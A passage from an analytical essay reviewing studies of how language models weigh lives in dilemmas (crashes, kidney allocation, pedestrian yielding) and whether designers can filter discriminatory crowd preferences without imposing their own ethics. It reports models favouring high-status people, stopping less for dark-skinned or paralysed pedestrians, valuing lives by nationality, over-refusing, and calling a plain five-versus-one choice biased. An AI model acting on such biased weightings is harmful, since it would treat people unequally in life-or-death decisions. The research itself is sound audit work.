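| Favours executives twice as strongly as people do | 0.35 |
| Does not care how many people die | 0.51 |
| Ignores age, sex, fitness and status | 0.63 |
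| Chooses at random on every attribute | 1.07 |

A model that followed Germany's ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics would have to ignore age, sex, fitness and status, which would put it at a distance of 0.63 from the list of human preferences. A model that copied all four discriminatory preferences but ignored the number of deaths would rank above it. Ignoring status adds as much to a model's distance as choosing the executive 85% of the time.

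Takemoto cautions that his score measures agreement with an average of mostly Western respondents, not with a universal moral standard. But he suggests that larger models and extended reasoning would be more reliable in safety-critical uses, which follows only if matching that average is the goal. The score doesn't show whether the larger models came closer to the average by giving more weight to the number of deaths or by favouring executives more. Takemoto made the nine values for every model public, so anyone could recalculate the scores with a different target. If the target were zero for age, sex, fitness and status, an exact copy of human preferences would be 0.63 away from it.

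### Robots choosing between a chief executive and a homeless patient

The choice of target also matters in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*. Carmen Ng and Gjergji Kasneci wrote nine scenarios in which a robot must help one person or group before another, such as a rehabilitation robot choosing between a chief executive and a homeless patient. They set each scenario in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, in the local language, and collected 57,600 decisions from four models released in 2024 and early 2025.

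One study tested whether a model favoured the young, the larger group and people of high status more strongly in countries where Moral Machine respondents had done so. The model mostly did not. The overall result was 0.09, on a scale where 1 means that the countries came out in the same order as in the survey and 0 means no relation.

The models disagreed about status. In English, DeepSeek R1 chose the person of higher status about 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 90% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made opposite choices in different scenarios. In nine of the 16 versions of the rehabilitation scenario, it chose the homeless patient all 100 times. In 14 of the 16 versions of a scenario about rebooking tickets, it chose a celebrity over an ordinary traveller all 100 times. So a homeless patient's chance of being helped first would depend on which model the hospital bought.

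Ng and Kasneci's categories are awkward for anyone who thinks status should not count. They classify a model that gives the same answers in all four countries as having erased the cultural differences, even if the answers match because the model ignores status. Most of DeepSeek R1's English answers about status fell into the two most severe failure categories, partly because the model nearly always helped the person of lower status. Ng and Kasneci stress that they are describing, not prescribing, and that local norms may conflict with anti-discrimination law.

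An operator could easily introduce a discriminatory preference through prompts. In experiments, adding examples of each country's tendencies to the prompt and asking the model to reason raised the share of status results that followed the survey's order of countries from 31% to 81%.

### Kidney patients and single-factor rules

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models the same choices between kidney patients that people had faced in earlier surveys. They presented the study at a conference in June 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025.

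When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models, like most people, favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices were less predictable when patients differed in their number of dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preferred patients with fewer dependants.

The models also applied their preferences more rigidly than people did. Across 14 pairs of patients, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. When age, drinking and health all varied, some models chose based on a single factor. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, and two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

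People are more willing than the DeepSeek models to make exceptions to their preference for the young. Scores that Freedman and colleagues derived from human choices imply that people would give a kidney to a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission about two times in three. The DeepSeek models would choose the 30-year-old every time. A model can therefore share the public's preference for the young and still discriminate by age more than the public does.

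The models almost never chose to toss a coin, which people had done in about 30% of their answers in McElfresh and colleagues' survey. Rewording the option, for example as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models. *Who gets the kidney?*, a university news article by Fetzer (2026), quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may toss coins because "they don't want to accept agency". If so, the models may be decisive only because they have no responsibility to avoid.

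Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human choices. Qwen-3-14B improved most, from correctly predicting 58% of people's other choices to 77%. The models also began to toss coins, but over 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient. Nobody had filtered the training choices, so the training would also have passed on any prejudice behind them.

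### Cars deciding whether to stop

Few drivers ever choose between two deaths, but all of them decide whether to stop for pedestrians. American drivers are less likely to stop for Black pedestrians, who wait about 32% longer than white ones. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models show a similar bias, using a benchmark they called FairYield.

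The first test used written descriptions of 3,157 real traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. The researchers removed any mention of the pedestrian's sex, added personal characteristics such as "blind" or "wealthy", and asked four models whether the car should stop. Since nothing else in the scene changed, any difference in the answers came from the added words.

Qwen-3 stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text did not mention sex, but for only 61% of women. It stopped for 10% of paralysed pedestrians. Llama 3.1 stopped for almost everyone, though for only 95% of paralysed pedestrians. GPT-4o also stopped nearly every time, with a few differences of about half a percentage point between groups. For example, it stopped slightly more often for Jewish pedestrians than for Muslim, Christian or Sikh ones.

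The result for paralysed pedestrians may come from poor reasoning rather than hostility. A model told that a paralysed person is about to walk into the road might conclude that the person can't walk, so there is no reason to stop. But the person may be using a wheelchair, and would be in just as much danger as if the model were hostile.

The second test used photographs. Photographs that differ only in who is crossing are hard to find, so the researchers relied on each model's description of the scene. They kept the photographs where the model judged that the pedestrian meant to cross and could do so safely only if the car stopped. They then asked the model separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's sex, skin tone and other characteristics were.

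Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it described as having the lightest skin and for none of those it described as having dark skin. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of women and 28% of men. But the four models' typical stopping rates ranged from 1% to 30%, even when they had just judged that stopping was necessary. None of them is fit to drive, so this test is weaker evidence than the first of how a working car would treat different groups.

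All the models except GPT-4o were small, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Larger models might do better, but Yoldas and colleagues chose small ones partly because larger ones are hard to run inside a car.

On average, the models stopped more often when they had no information about who the pedestrian was. Yoldas and colleagues therefore suggest removing personal details before a model makes the decision. This would have to be done deliberately, because the model that wrote the traffic descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being asked. Removing explicit details may not be enough. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models in hospital emergency departments, cites work by Zhang in which proxies in clinical notes still triggered bias after explicit identifiers were removed.

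### Exchange rates between lives

Some researchers ask models directly how many lives of one kind are worth a given number of another. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between outcomes such as different numbers of lives in different countries. From these choices they fitted a curve for each country, in which the value of N lives is

a × ln(N) + b

Because ln is the natural logarithm, each additional life adds less value than the one before. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that equals one life in the other in value. By this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

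These rates can make a mild preference look extreme. Suppose that a is 1 for two countries and b is higher by 1 for the favoured one. One life there is then worth about 2.7 lives in the other country. If a were only one third for both countries, the same gap in b would make one life worth about 20. The rate is higher in the second case because the model is less sensitive to how many people die, not because it has a stronger preference for the favoured country.

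When a critic reworded the questions, GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. There is good evidence that GPT-4o favored some groups in its answers to the original questions, but it doesn't show that the model would consistently value those groups' lives more in a real emergency.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. However, its questions about countries cover which one a model trusts more and whose growing influence it would welcome. A model could trust one government more than another and still value the lives of both countries' citizens equally.

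### Tests of newer models

Two 2026 studies test how personal details affect the moral judgments of newer models, though mostly outside life-and-death cases. For *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) wrote ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in a detail such as race, age or criminal record. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict within three of the ten sets, GPT-5.5 within two, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash within one each. With extended reasoning, each of the four models changed its verdict within one set.

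This is mildly encouraging, but ten sets are too few to rank the models. The measure also records only whether a verdict changed, so a model that was harsher on a minority would score the same as one that was harsher on the majority. Some changes may be reasonable, since many people think a criminal record should sometimes count.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, looked for unfairness that models might show only when a person's identity is less obvious. They gave 100 everyday dilemmas to 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1. One version stated each person's sex and race or religion. In another, the model had to work them out from a logic puzzle.

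Models switched from an answer that helped the person to one that harmed them 4.4 percentage points more often with the puzzle than with the plain label, but switched in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often. Nearly all the models solved more than 93% of the hardest puzzles, and the shift remained when the researchers counted only correct solutions.

Shafiei and colleagues conclude that training has taught models to be careful when they see a demographic label, without making them fair in general. That fits the results, but solving a puzzle might itself change how a model answers, and the baseline version of each dilemma contained no puzzle. The pattern also did not hold for GPT-4o and two other models, which became more favourable to the person when they had to solve the puzzle.

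### Inherited prejudice and trained preferences

A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, then goes through further training that shapes its answers. Prejudice learned from the text can remain after the further training, which can also create new preferences. Qwen-2.5-VL's treatment of dark-skinned pedestrians resembles the behaviour of American drivers, so it plausibly comes from the text. That explanation is less plausible for GPT-4o's low valuation of American lives, which is not an obvious prejudice to pick up from largely English text. The researchers tested finished models, so their results don't prove where either preference came from.

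Comparing a model before and after further training gives better evidence. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues, 2026) used 50 trolley dilemmas with a criminal on one side, and counted choosing the criminal as bias. The probability of that answer was 16% for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and 96% for a version of the same size trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. For a similar pair of Llama models, it rose from 1% to 59%. The researchers calculated the figures for the retrained models slightly differently, but that probably doesn't explain such large gaps. An engineer who had tested the original models for this preference would have had to test the retrained ones too.

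Training can also affect moral choices it did not target. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one copy of GPT-4o to pursue its own interest in simple economic games and another to follow a rule that everyone could adopt. When asked about self-driving cars, both copies approved of cars that save the most people. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy such a car when family members were at risk, whereas the other copy's answers did not depend on who the passengers were.

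Efforts to remove bias can go too far. Aggarwal and colleagues asked a Gemini model whether saving five people without disabilities instead of one person with a disability was biased. The model called this a "clear bias", although five deaths are worse than one on almost any view and nobody had said that disability was the reason for the choice.

### Refusals

Many models decline to answer some of these questions, and how researchers treat the refusals can change the result. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) describes 1,000 answers by GPT-4o to a trolley dilemma, of which 303 were a clear yes, 207 were a clear no, 54 discussed the dilemma without reaching a verdict, and the other 436 were apparently refusals. Yes answers make up 30% of all the responses but 59% of the clear verdicts. The Center for AI Safety drops refusals from its rankings, so a model that usually declined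 to rank two countries could still appear to have a firm preference between them.

A refusal can also hide a preference from auditors. GPT-4o would not guess the sex or ethnicity of the pedestrians in FairYield's photographs, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave it out of that test. The refusal may protect pedestrians' privacy, but their appearance could still affect whether the model tells the car to stop. Yoldas and colleagues point out that auditors may have to bypass such protections to find out.

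Refusing to rank two patients could be a sensible filter if a doctor then makes the decision. But a self-driving car with failed brakes can't pass the decision to a person. If its model gives no answer, the car will do whatever its engineers set as the default, such as staying on course.

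## Whether a filter can avoid the designer's own ethics

Anyone who screens public preferences before using them invites a charge of circularity. Savulescu and colleagues raise it against their own procedure, CREP, in a footnote. In steps, the argument is:

1. To discard a preference, a designer needs a standard that separates the preferences to keep from those to discard.
2. Such a standard is itself a moral view, or depends on one.
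3. The designer chooses the standard.
4. Therefore the designer's moral view determines which preferences can influence the machine, and the crowd's answers decide only what that view leaves open.

If this is right, crowdsourcing loses much of its appeal. Researchers turned to the public because ethicists disagree about what should happen in crashes, but filtering returns the decision to one ethicist or engineer.

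A filter that relies on the designer's ethics still leaves the crowd something to decide. A designer who removed age, sex, fitness and status from the Moral Machine results would keep five other preferences, including some that divide ethicists, such as whether to protect pedestrians before passengers. The objection to such a filter matters most where the designer and the crowd disagree, because the designer's view always prevails there.

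A defender of filtering can deny step 2 by finding a standard that doesn't depend on ethics, or deny step 3 by letting someone other than the designer choose. Seven standards are worth testing to see whether they support either reply.

### Consistent answers and uncontested claims

Savulescu and colleagues deny step 2. They argue that a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently when its wording changes, exposes an inconsistency. A designer, they say, can see this without any ethics. They add that screening may rely on moral claims that nobody contests, such as that a victim's skin colour is irrelevant.

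Checking for consistency works well against three of the four discriminatory preferences. Support for women, fit people and executives mostly disappeared when researchers added a neutral answer. An inconsistency shows only that one of two answers is unreliable, so the designer must still decide which to trust. In this case, trusting the answers given with three options is a fairly safe judgment about surveys, because people could still pick either of the original two.

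Deciding that two questions are the same can require a moral judgment, though. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) compare the standard trolley dilemma with one in which a bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push anyone. A utilitarian would call these answers inconsistent because both cases weigh one death against five, whereas a Kantian would see a difference because pushing someone uses him merely as a means. A test that compared answers about swerving with answers about staying on course would raise the same dispute.

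When Bigman and Gray reworded the neutral answer, support for ignoring age fell, but support for ignoring the number of victims fell further. A designer who discarded the preference for the young because it depends on wording would have similar grounds for discarding the preference for saving more lives. This filter would also keep the preference of a respondent who favours his own ethnic group in every wording.

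A filter that relied only on literally uncontested claims would remove nothing, because the people who hold a preference contest the claim that condemns it. A respondent who wants cars to prioritise white people, for example, disputes that skin colour is irrelevant. "Uncontested" therefore has to mean "uncontested among reasonable people" or "uncontested among moral philosophers", and someone has to decide who belongs to that group.

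Whether a norm counts as uncontested can depend on whose agreement is measured. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) reports that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. The claim that gay people deserve equal treatment would probably pass as uncontested in most philosophy departments, but not in a worldwide survey. Agreement on a word can also hide disagreement about its meaning. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that people who all value truthfulness define it in conflicting ways, and respondents to the crash surveys may likewise have meant different things by treating victims "equally".

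If philosophers are the reference group, the standard removes the preferences for women and for executives. The preference for fitness is less clear, because doctors sometimes have a reason to consider frailty, a similar trait. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several countries' guidelines told doctors to assess frailty when rationing intensive care. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *Frailty Triage* that this is not unjust discrimination, because frailty affects a patient's chance of survival, remaining years and quality of life. *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* (2024) reports the opposing concern that frailty scales and age criteria may be "intrinsically discriminatory", and notes that disabled people took legal action. The Moral Machine's preference for athletes over large people has much weaker support than frailty scores do, so a designer could probably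 discard it for self-driving cars.

Savulescu and colleagues' reply does not work for preferences about age. Persad and Joffe argue for giving younger patients priority when life-saving treatment is scarce. John Harris thinks that people who want to go on living have equal claims, and the German ethics commission banned distinctions by age. Whether age should count is contested, so neither answer can serve as a neutral premise. Savulescu and colleagues accept this and pass the question on to the ethical theories, which also disagree. Their reply justifies discarding answers that hardly anyone would defend on reflection, but when thoughtful people do defend a preference, someone has to take a side.

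### Second thoughts

The designer seems to have no part in the filtering if respondents correct their own answers. Judging by the Moral Machine's sliders, self-correction removes the same three preferences as the consistency standard. It also gives a clearer answer on the fourth, the preference for the young, because users still expressed it.

A filter that relies on people's considered views assumes that those views have more authority than first reactions. Few people would object to that, but researchers disagree about what counts as a considered view. Savulescu and colleagues trust what people do over what they say. Kazeev and Phan trust people's stated ideals over their conduct, because people say they want honest AI but reward answers that agree with them. For a person who believes in equality but behaves like a bigot, the two rules give opposite results, so the designer has to decide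 whether the AI should follow his ideals or his conduct.

In 2004, the computer scientist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would do what humanity would collectively want if people knew more and reasoned better. Kazeev and Phan object that this requires fully working out what such people would want. The designer would also have to decide which changes in people's views were improvements, since longer reflection might make people more tolerant or more devout.

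### The law

Following the law leaves the designer less choice than the other standards do. Germany's section 1e rules out the preferences based on sex, fitness and age, and presumably the one based on status, so a car company can filter them out without deciding for itself whether, for example, age should matter.

A filter based on law assumes that a legislature has the authority to decide which preferences to exclude. That is plausible in a democracy, but it is still a moral view. The University of Texas rejected Sweatt because a statute required it to, so a filter based on Texan law at that time would have preserved the prejudice. Kazeev and Phan include lawfulness among the standards that every AI should meet, but they mean that officials should apply rules predictably and to everyone, not that every statute is just. They cite a count of 67 countries that criminalise consensual same-sex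 activity. A company that obeyed every law would have to adopt such rules where it sold its products, unless it made exceptions for laws it considered unjust, and then it would be relying on its own ethics again.

The law may also have no rule, as British law still has none on how to weight lives in a crash. Where a rule exists, it reflects somebody's ethics. Section 1e, for example, drew on the views of a commission that a minister had appointed.

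### The veil of ignorance

Choosing behind a veil of ignorance removes fewer preferences than its reputation suggests. It would remove an executive's preference for sparing executives if he held it because he is one, but not a preference that people would hold whoever they turned out to be. It gives no reason to discard the preference for women, it might let cars favour executives, and in the ventilator experiment it strengthened the preference for the young.

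The standard also needs two moral premises. One, which Rawls rejected, is that people should choose as if they had equal odds of being anyone affected. The other concerns who might be behind the veil, which all the experiments assumed would be a human being. If a respondent might turn out to be the dog, the survey's strongest preference, putting humans before animals, would need a new defence. Savulescu and colleagues themselves suggest that future people may come to see this preference as a prejudice.

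### Agreement among ethical theories

CREP's comparison with ethical theories removes the preference for women but gives no clear result on age, status or fitness. Its ethical assumptions lie in the choice of theories. Savulescu and colleagues describe two ways to choose them. Deliberators could use principles that the population shares, which makes the policy more legitimate but may let in popular but harmful views. Or they could use the theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. Savulescu and colleagues prefer the second, while giving some weight to the first, so professional philosophers largely decide what can pass the filter.

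Deliberators could avoid choosing a single moral theory by giving each theory a probability. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss one such rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each option, a deliberator multiplies the value each theory gives it by her confidence in that theory and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total.

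Suppose a car must hit either a 10-year-old with 70 years left or an 80-year-old with 10 years left. Always sparing the child saves 30 more years of life on average than choosing at random. A deliberator is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in the Kantian view, on which ranking people by age is wrong. She counts the extra years as 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the wrong is as bad as losing x years of life, she subtracts 0.4x, so she should let cars favour the child if x is below 45 and forbid it if x is above 45. Neither theory gives a value for x, since Kantians don't measure a violation of equal standing in years of life. The deliberator has to supply it, along with her confidence in each theory. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a rule for weighing theories this way can justify a policy only as well as the rule itself is justified.

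### Citizens' deliberation

Citizens' panels leave the choice to members of the public who, unlike most survey respondents, have had time to learn and argue. For *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (2021), Kuylen, Kim and colleagues held online workshops where 22 members of the British public discussed whether age, frailty and quality of life should affect who gets intensive care. The "fair innings" argument gained surprisingly little support. In a summary for a medical ethics blog, Kuylen and colleagues wrote that participants preferred saving lives to saving years of life and were concerned about vulnerable people.

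This result undercuts two of the main arguments for favouring the young. But 22 people in one country cannot represent the public, and they were asked about hospitals, not self-driving cars. Someone who rejects those two arguments might still favour a child for another reason. The researchers did not ask about sex or social status, so we cannot tell from this study how deliberation would affect the Moral Machine's other discriminatory preferences.

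Steingrüber and Baum describe a "bootstrapping problem". A deliberation counts as democratic only if it is inclusive, free and equal, and some of the people affected might reject any of these moral requirements. A traditionalist who thinks that elders should decide for a community has not agreed that a 20-year-old's voice should count as much as his. If the organisers cannot justify their procedure to him, it is unclear how its outcome can bind him. Steingrüber and Baum think defenders of democratic methods must answer this problem, but do not claim that it is fatal. Organisers also face smaller choices, such as which experts to invite and what to put in the briefing papers.

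### What the seven standards remove

The table shows how each standard treats the four discriminatory preferences from the Moral Machine.

| Standard | Women over men | Executives over homeless people | Fit over large | Young over old | Moral premise it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across wordings | Discard | Discard | Discard | Unclear, since answers shift | Which differences between questions don't matter morally |
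| Respondents' second thoughts | Discard | Discard | Discard | Keep for many | Which of a person's conflicting views has authority |
| Uncontested moral claims | Discard | Discard | Probably discard | No verdict | Whose disagreement counts |
| The law (Germany) | Discard | Presumably discard | Discard | Discard | That the legislature may settle the question |
| Veil of ignorance | No verdict | May keep | Depends on the crash | Keep | That equal odds of being anyone make a choice fair |
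| Agreement among theories | Discard | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Which theories count, and how much |
| Citizens' deliberation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Weakens two arguments for it | That participants are equals, and who they are |

The last column supports step 2 of the circularity argument, since every standard needs a moral premise. But some premises are more controversial than others. Hardly anyone would deny that a question about men and women stays essentially the same when a neutral answer is added, while people disagree deeply about whether a Kantian or a utilitarian has the better view of age.

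In the columns on sex, status and fitness, the designer's choice of standard often makes little difference. Five of the seven standards discard the preference for women, and four discard or probably discard the preferences for executives and for fit people. Two of those four use the same group of experiments, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, designers with quite different ethics could reach the same filter. On age, the result depends on the standard. A designer who chose German law would remove the preference for the young, while one who relied on respondents' second thoughts would keep it.

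### Checking a filter against the truth

If two radiologists disagree about whether to label a scan as cancer, a biopsy may show who was right, but there is no comparable test for moral judgments. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark of how ethical an AI system is would need moral facts to measure against, and that researchers can't simply assume that such facts exist and that we know them. They leave open whether moral facts exist.

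A designer who corrects the crowd's moral judgments needs to know which corrections are right, and no independent test can show that either. A hospital that corrects bad cancer labels can measure whether its model then finds more tumours, but a carmaker that removes the preference for sparing the young has no similar way to measure whether its cars have become more moral. If two designers filter the same data differently, collecting more data will not show which of them filtered it correctly.

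Even if every filter relies on ethics, some can be better than others. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a similar puzzle about how we can be sure that coercing people is wrong if we are deeply uncertain about morality. They suggest that we may be fairly sure of some moral claims while doubting others. Someone who filters survey data can give the same answer. Most people are more confident that a homeless person's life matters as much as an executive's than they are of any ethical theory, or of any argument that moral knowledge is impossible. A filter based on such a claim relies on a part of ethics that is fairly certain and widely shared.

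### Whether unfiltered data are neutral

A designer who distrusted all seven standards could not make the machine neutral by leaving the data alone. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's judgments cannot replace moral reasoning and only moves it elsewhere, often out of sight. Somebody still decides whose views to collect, how to ask for them and how to combine them.

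The Moral Machine's results depend partly on its designers' choices. The designers left out race, allowed only two answers and counted every visitor equally. Their weighting also affected the order of the preferences. If Awad and colleagues had given equal weight to dilemmas with the same kind of character on both sides, the same answers would have shown a stronger preference for sparing people who cross legally than for sparing the young. A carmaker that adopted the unfiltered ranking would therefore also be adopting their choice of weights.

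Treating survey results as instructions also requires a moral judgment. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that the Moral Machine data describe what people say they want a car to do, which does not imply what a car ought to do. They note that Awad and colleagues carefully presented the survey as descriptive, but several members of the team helped build a voting system from the same data, and that system is plainly a proposal about how cars should behave.

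One way to justify using unfiltered answers is to treat the crowd as a source of knowledge. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely than not to be right and judges independently. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. But if a shared prejudice makes each voter right only 45% of the time, the majority is right less than 0.1% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further. Someone who uses unfiltered answers as evidence therefore has to believe that the public is more often right than wrong on every attribute in the survey, including status. That is a moral judgment about the public, and the respondents' own second thoughts about status are evidence against it. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes there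 is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that led people to consult the public.

This counter-charge shows that refusing to filter doesn't avoid the problem, because step 2 applies to the survey as well as to the filter. But it doesn't show that any particular filter is good, since a designer who removed all sympathy for jaywalkers could also reply that the survey was never neutral.

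### Declared and hidden standards

Suppose two companies delete the preference for executives from the same data. One does it during data cleaning without disclosing it, while the other publishes the rule, its reasons and the results before and after. Their cars behave identically, and the circularity argument applies to both, but only the second company's customers, critics and potential victims can find the moral premise behind the deletion and dispute it.

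Kazeev and Phan base their defence of filtering on this difference. They note that even researchers who want AI to reflect the diversity of human values exclude hateful or unreasonable views. Kazeev and Phan think such limits should be stated openly and not presented as small departures from following the public. They propose that every AI meet a minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would publish each version of the standard with its rationale, and affected communities, researchers and regulators could challenge it. Beyond that minimum, systems could adapt to local values. Training on raters' choices, by contrast, adopts whatever preferences the company could afford to sample, and outsiders can hardly see what these were.

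Kazeev and Phan also try to answer the objection that the floor reflects one culture. They admit that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor is judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

External benchmarks work better against false beliefs than against prejudice. A test of accuracy would remove preferences that depend on false beliefs, such as the belief that homeless people are all thieves. It would not remove the preferences of a respondent who knows the facts and simply thinks executives matter more. Kazeev and Phan leave a question to local values if no external benchmark settles it and neither answer breaches the floor. No benchmark measures how much a life matters, so in a country without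 a law like Germany's, whether to favor executives would seem to be left to local values. Kazeev and Phan clearly don't want that, since they expect the floor to stop an AI from endorsing caste segregation. But it is hard to see which of the floor's four parts would do so where the law permitted segregation. They avoid much of the ethical controversy by choosing standards that don't address the question. A filter against prejudice would need a further commitment to people's equal worth, which they could also declare but could not derive from an external benchmark.

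Publishing a standard addresses complaints about its legitimacy, but not complaints that it is wrong. The German commission published its ban on distinctions by age, so people who think cars should spare children know whom to argue with, but they have no less reason to disagree with the ban.

### Who should set the standard

*Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave, not as the final standard, and concludes that some procedure must separate legitimate differences from preventable harm. That leaves open who should run the procedure. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that where reasonable people disagree, neither crowdsourcing, training on human feedback nor training on a written constitution gives an AI's controversial outputs enough moral support or political legitimacy. Steingrüber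 and Baum think this confuses the methods with the choice of values. All three methods build values into a machine, and either experts or the public can choose those values, so replacing a crowdsourced model with a constitution does not settle who decides.

The case for involving the public is strongest where people cannot avoid the result. Steingrüber and Baum compare an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat with a supermarket that sells only vegan food. Neither coerces anyone as long as customers can go elsewhere, so one remedy is to offer several AI systems with different values. This may suit chatbots, but it does not help pedestrians, who do not choose which car might hit them. If cars were programmed differently, a pedestrian's fate would only depend on which one she encountered. Rules for crashes therefore need to be justified to people who never bought the car, and a carmaker's own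 ethics board can't provide that justification.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that stakeholders negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system, according to its role. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a similar hope that people who disagree about values may still agree on a fair way of deciding, provided they can contest the result later. Kazeev and Phan worry that if enough of the negotiators are prejudiced, a fair procedure will endorse the prejudice. This is a danger for homeless people, who are few and would have little bargaining power, and it is a reason to put some protections beyond negotiation, as constitutions do.

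Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of experts and public, at least for some uses, and describe several ways to divide the work. For example, the public could say which reasons matter, and experts could add missing reasons or veto particular ones. A veto suits the preferences for women, executives and fit people, because respondents tend to abandon these preferences, so an expert would rarely be overruling a settled view. A veto on age would override a conviction that many people keep after reflection, and philosophers are as divided on it as the public. An elected legislature has a better claim to decide that question than experts or engineers, because voters can remove it and a later parliament can change the rule. But children, unlike pensioners, cannot vote, so the people with most at stake are not equally able to press their case.
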